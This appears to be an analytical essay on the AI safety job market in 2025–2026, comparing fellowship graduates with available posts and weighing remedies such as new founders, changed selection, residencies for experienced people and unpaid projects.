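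One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a hiring round who looked ready to advance. Kairos and Constellation's figure was zero to five, a difference that is hard to explain unless employers disagree about how much a newcomer must know about AI safety. Several participants in the first round thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years or decades to develop. If they are right, employers could fill some of these posts by requiring less AI safety knowledge at the start.

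But another organisation found that candidates with strong operational résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. The sample also leans towards frustrated people, because most of the professionals came forward after reading the first article. The interviewers did not separate those who had found a job from those still looking.

### Fellows and places compared

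In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that MATS fellowship applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while "deployed research talent" was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of applications per deployed researcher grows 1.44-fold a year (1.8 ÷ 1.25) and roughly triples in three years (1.44³ ≈ 2.99).

This is evidence only about the surplus at entry, and some of the growth may come from repeat applicants. Kidd used the figures to argue for more founders and training programs, but admitted that the post was less substantiated than he would have liked.

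A comparison of graduates with jobs needs a figure for the size of the field. Kairos and Constellation spoke of "a few thousand researchers". If there are 3,000 and their number grows by 25% a year, the field gains 750 places, against at least 2,000 fellows. That leaves out a good deal, and most of the corrections narrow the gap:

| Step | Fellows looking for a job | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the 2026 estimate, and 25% growth | 2,250 | 750 |
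| Leave out part-timers: 600 in SPAR, 130 in AI Safety Camp | 1,520 | 750 |
| Leave out the 11% who go on to another fellowship | about 1,350 | 750 |
| Leave out a fifth who return to university | about 1,080 | 750 |
| Add the posts of the 10% of researchers who leave each year | about 1,080 | 1,050 |

The shares for returning students and departing researchers are assumptions, chosen only to show how much they affect the ratio of fellows to places. With these assumptions, it falls from three fellows per place to roughly one. The table probably lowers the ratio too much, because some part-timers do want a job in the field. It also gives every place to a fellow, although employers say they prefer experienced people, many of whom never did a fellowship.

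The size of the field matters even more. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time technical staff, growing by 21% a year, and 500 non-technical staff, growing by about 30%. At those rates it would add only about 275 places a year, and even the reduced figure of 1,080 fellows is almost four times that.

That count is almost certainly too low, because it covers only organisations its author could identify as working on AI safety. It lists ten people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there estimated that the centre had about 18. Commenters also pointed to missing Chinese groups and to academics who do safety work without using the label. Some entries were too high, however. A member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

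MATS commissioned a new headcount in spring 2026. The contractor who compiled it wrote in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) that counting was difficult because some people hold positions at several organisations, contractors are easy to miss, and many groups spend only part of their time on AI. He also wrote that his snapshot came just before a "flood of 2026 funding", so the number of jobs may have grown faster than 25% since then, though how many went to juniors would still depend on who could supervise them.

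### Vacancies in autumn 2026

Vacancy figures for the whole field would help to settle this, but the evidence from autumn 2026 is slight. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, is one of the field's larger employers. Its *Current openings* page listed eight entries. Four of them, including one for a research director, only invited expressions of interest. The other four were for an engineering lead, a workstream lead, a senior software engineer, and a research engineer or research scientist. Of these four titles, only the last did not indicate seniority. MATS's first autumn cohort was due to finish on 4 December.

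## Proposed remedies and the objections to them

### More founders

Hobbhahn called for more organisations in 2023 because existing employers grew slowly. Kidd made a similar case in November 2025, but put more weight on status. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argued that researchers get more prestige, better pay and easier access to advisers than founders do, so people who could build organisations do research instead or leave the field. He also thought that people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical and cautious, unlike typical founders. He wanted career advisers to recommend founding as a path, funders to invite proposals for new organisations, and podcasts to interview more founders. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he had founded such an organisation himself.

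One commenter suggested that founders might matter more than other hires, because an existing organisation that loses a candidate can usually hire someone almost as good, but without its founder a new organisation and all its jobs might never exist. Whether the field gains places also depends on where the founder comes from. If a senior researcher who supervises three juniors leaves to start a non-profit and hires three people, the non-profit has three new jobs, but the old employer can now supervise three fewer people. The field can absorb more people only if the founder ends up supervising more people than before or brings in supervisors from outside the field.

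Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, objected that founding an organisation is very hard and that people should generally get some experience in the field first. Founders constantly have to make difficult judgements with no mentor to defer to, and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. Nanda expected most attempts to found interpretability organisations to fail, and struggled to think of a successful one without a highly experienced co-founder. Apollo Research may be an exception. When it came up, one commenter pointed to its chief operating officer, but another replied that his experience was not in AI safety.

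Kidd answered that founding, like research, is best learned by doing. When he first asked Nanda to mentor at MATS, Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience, and Kidd now considers him one of the field's most impactful mentors. That is one example chosen with hindsight, and a MATS mentor has the support of a program, which a founder lacks. Kidd also agreed that strong researchers should found research startups, and mainly defended less experienced founders in field-building, advocacy and product development. So even on his view, a recent graduate who cannot find a research job is usually a poor candidate to start a research organisation, and would benefit from new ones mainly by working for them.

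Other commenters doubted that new organisations would do useful work. Unlike an ordinary startup, which loses customers if its product is bad, a safety non-profit depends on funders, AI companies and local prestige, so it can grow while achieving little. Oliver Habryka, who had assessed AI Safety Camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, expected many young founders to end up selling training environments (practice tasks for AI models) to the big AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such startups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. Habryka replied that the business had only just become highly profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within a year or two.

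### Slower growth or different selection

Kidd's plan depends on programs keeping their standards high while many more people apply. Habryka thought they could not. He argued that some of the people a program rejects will turn against it, because they think they deserve the field's resources, and that the worst of them will try to weaken its judgement to get in. Every signal then becomes less reliable for selectors. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

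Another commenter argued for slower growth without assuming that any applicants are hostile. When a group grows fast, newcomers start teaching the next arrivals before they have had time to absorb what existing members know. Selection also takes up skilled people's time, and good candidates get lost among thousands of applications.

Kidd replied that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants, and that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought the median participant had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts. He said half of them could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd rejected that claim and pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. He added that mentor ratings, job placements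 and scores on a standard coding test had all risen.

The falling acceptance rate doesn't settle the argument, because it measures only how many people apply for each place, not how strong they are or how well selectors can judge them. Suppose a program with 50 places has 150 applicants, 60 of them strong, and its tests pass 80% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones. Then 48 strong applicants and 9 weak ones pass. If the program fills its places at random from those who pass, about 84% of the cohort will be strong. Now suppose applications rise to 1,160 but only 90 of the applicants are strong. The same tests pass 72 strong applicants and 107 weak ones. The acceptance rate has fallen from 33% to 4.3%, and the strong share of the cohort has fallen from 84% to 40%. If the extra applicants had been as good as the first ones, the strong share would have stayed at 84%.

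Habryka made the same point, saying that his theory predicts a falling acceptance rate, so only a rising one would have counted against it. Kidd replied that he had not meant the rate as evidence by itself. The slight rise to about 5.5% for summer 2026 doesn't show that the cohort got worse either.

The technical scores are better evidence, but mostly for a point Habryka did not dispute, since he allowed that recent fellows might be better machine-learning researchers. He suspected that mentor ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only that skill, and Kidd said this was basically correct and a good thing. Their real disagreement is over whether a fellow should understand the strategic arguments about AI risk or whether strong technical work is enough.

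A participant who attended both the fourth cohort, in 2023, and the eighth, in 2025, partly supported each of them. He guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The eighth cohort had fewer people who impressed him, but also fewer who were very incompetent. Some people in the eighth seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. This is one person's memory of two groups, but it is consistent with a selection process that has become better at removing weak candidates and worse at finding unusual ones. That change would help employers who need reliable people to run experiments, but it would be a loss if, as some critics believe, a few exceptional researchers produce most of the value.

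Another commenter suggested an innocent explanation for the decline. The first cohorts may have drawn on people who had cared about AI safety for years and were waiting for such a program, leaving later cohorts to draw on people newer to the subject.

Smaller cohorts would leave fewer graduates without jobs only by turning away more applicants. Selecting participants differently would change which jobs graduates suit without changing either number. The participant who attended twice proposed a test, taken without internet access, on basic questions such as why a trained AI system might seek power. One mentor had begun choosing fellows who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking, without feeling much pressure to produce something visible. He recognised that a fellow's career benefits most from a project other people can easily assess. Fellows who follow his approach take a risk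 in the job market until employers can recognise good judgement in some other way.

### Changes to training and hiring

Employers whom MATS interviewed wanted to watch candidates for longer and in realistic conditions, because three months is often too short to judge a fellow. MATS had already moved in this direction by accepting 75% of fellows from its previous program into a six-month extension, according to Kidd. Longer evaluation addresses employers' fear of a bad hire, but it takes more of mentors' scarce time per person.

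Some employers suggested the reverse, a four-week work trial used only for hiring. They thought it would let them screen four to five times as many candidates, but with less research output. Only three such trials fit back to back in a twelve-week fellowship, so they presumably expected supervisors to watch more people at once.

These two proposals conflict, because with a fixed amount of supervision, an employer that tries out more people learns less about each. A short trial followed by a longer placement for the best candidates would be a reasonable compromise, but if three months is too short to recognise an independent researcher, so is four weeks. The short trial suits a team that wants someone to run experiments on its existing agenda and needs to know whether that person fits in. But it excludes many people who already have a job, since few can take a month off.

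A standard mentor assessment, rating every fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence, would cost much less. This addresses the problem of references, particularly for capable fellows whose mentors are not well known. But mentors want their fellows to find work, so they have the same reason to be generous as the professors whose letters employers ignore. Programs could counter this by giving employers each mentor's average rating, so that a high score from a strict mentor counts for more.

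Fellows could also build skills by working on large shared codebases, as engineers at AI companies do. This would give them some preparation for implementation work, though it would not replace years in industry. For governance, MATS recommended placements in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. Interviewees had met technically strong candidates who did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Placements seem a good remedy because people learn much of this only on the job.

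All of these changes could help fill a post that is open because the employer trusts none of the applicants. They would not help a team that has reached its headcount limit, and would do little for one whose senior staff already supervise as many people as they can.

### Training generalists

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency for generalists, which ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August. Residents received $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. They spent the first few weeks meeting people in the field and refining proposals, then carried out a project with a budget and help from experienced generalists. Some could stay for another three months.

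The organisers hoped to place a majority of job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months. This target measures hiring, which a retention rate does not, but the 12 months end in August 2027, so it is too early to judge the result.

*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the residency's early work: a directory of candidates for several organisations to share, support for university groups, and residents working as chiefs of staff at new and growing organisations. Two residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, were setting up Lateral Workshop, a free three-day program for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two more programs that came out of the residency: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people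 moving into policy.

A chief of staff can free a research director to supervise another junior researcher, which directly adds a position. A shared directory helps employers find people they would otherwise miss. Many of the other projects recruit or train more newcomers, so they will make the queue for jobs longer unless they bring in senior people, who are scarce.

The residency also had more applicants than it could take. In May 2026, BlueDot Impact held an online panel on how much AI safety needed generalists. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* recounts that some attendees had just been rejected by the residency and were frustrated to hear about an urgent shortage when there were so few openings. Another critic, Ochotnicka, called the residency a fantastic first step but wanted opportunities for people with decades of experience who cannot move to California for weeks. The program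 had 27 places, so it could not have taken many of them anyway.

### Recruiting experienced people

Two programs announced later in 2026 are for senior people. Anthropic opened a residency for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research full-time. Applicants do not need a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks to six months. Each resident gets an Anthropic mentor, a computing budget and time for study, and works on a problem that the company's researchers have outlined. Pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Applications closed on 22 November.

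Anthropic reasons that research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in other fields often do this well already. If so, it may be quicker to teach a physics professor about AI than to wait for a recent graduate to acquire a professor's judgement. The professor still needs a mentor at first, and mentors are the scarcest people in the field, so the residency adds to their work unless residents later supervise others. Anthropic wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research, at the company or elsewhere, but few non-profits could match the pay.

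MATS announced its own residency in August 2026, for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. They stay for 6 to 24 months on one of three tracks: moving into AI safety from a related field, pursuing an independent agenda as a staff researcher, or founding a new agenda or organisation. The residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to cleverhack. The founding track requires at least one applicant on each team to have relevant research experience or show research ability, which partly addresses Nanda's objection.

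The first track is also open to MATS alumni who are temporarily unable to join a frontier lab. For them, the residency is partly a place to wait, and a good one because they earn a salary and build a record of work. Letting them apply also means that some people who have completed a fellowship will compete with newcomers for a second program. The first residents start in early 2027.

### Starting without admission

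These programs reject most applicants. According to figures cleverhack took from a May 2026 roadmap, selective full-time programs accept 3% to 10% of applicants and part-time remote ones accept about 20%. People are therefore often advised to start without a program. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* recommends taking some BlueDot courses, meeting people at events, reading widely and then starting a project, for which "you don't need permission or a full-time role". It says many problems remain unsolved because the people skilled enough to notice them have no time to fix them.

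The advice costs the field almost nothing, and it suits students and workers with free evenings. It is harder for people with children, debts or a visa that depends on an employer. A founder commented on Kidd's post that making one's own opportunities takes more financial stability than many people have. Another commenter complained that the field expects builders to prove their commitment by putting up with low status and poor support, but happily accepts researchers drawn by interesting or prestigious work.

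Unpaid work needs someone who can vouch for it, which a project done alone doesn't provide. Someone who organises an event for an existing group, or fixes a tool that a research team uses, is more likely to get a reference than someone who builds a new website for the field. The advice to do unpaid work can help a capable person get noticed, but it doesn't give them an income or create the job they hope to get afterwards.

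### Continued spending, and the risk of helping capabilities

Funders might reasonably ask why they should pay to train more researchers if employers cannot hire all the current graduates. MATS answers that the field needs people who can work with growing independence and eventually mentor others, which would let it take on more juniors. The Generator Residency's organisers added that many people expected funding to grow considerably over the next two to three years, and that the money would go unspent without people to run projects.

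Under both arguments, programs may train more people than the field can hire for a while. The arguments are more persuasive for programs that train supervisors, managers and grantmakers than for those that add junior experimenters, since a junior researcher who leaves the field because they can't find a job never becomes a mentor. The Generator Residency's organisers themselves thought additional researchers were bringing smaller returns, especially outside the top tenth.

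One commenter on Kidd's post described a sceptic's view that MATS uses scarce charitable money to train staff for extremely well-resourced companies. By Kidd's figures, 27% of the alumni who work on AI safety do so at for-profit companies, or about 22% of all alumni. Most of the benefit therefore goes elsewhere, but the companies could afford to pay for the share they receive.

A more serious worry is that training programs help make AI more powerful. Another commenter helped MIRI recruit at workshops called AIRCS for much of 2018 to 2020. The participant he had most obviously influenced arrived with little interest in AI safety and left intending to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still there in 2025. The commenter thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm. But he warned that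 a recruiter who changes someone's career in a few conversations has almost no control over what that person does next, and that the people who are easiest to persuade may be the most easily confused.

Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs, which would be about nine of the 446 alumni. By the ratio MATS suggested in 2023, those nine would cancel out the work of one or two safety researchers, and the loss would be small even at a much less favourable ratio.

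The 22% who do safety work at companies matter far more to this dispute because there are about 98 of them. Habryka thought that safety researchers at frontier labs had come under pressure to understate the risks, and that this had set the field back enormously. Kidd thought their work had real value, though he conceded that sending alumni to some of the companies they now join might later look like a mistake. For anyone who shares Habryka's view, a graduate hired by a frontier lab's safety team counts as a successful placement but may be doing harm. Kidd's 2% covers only frontier labs, so it leaves out any graduates who found no safety job and went to build AI products at other companies.
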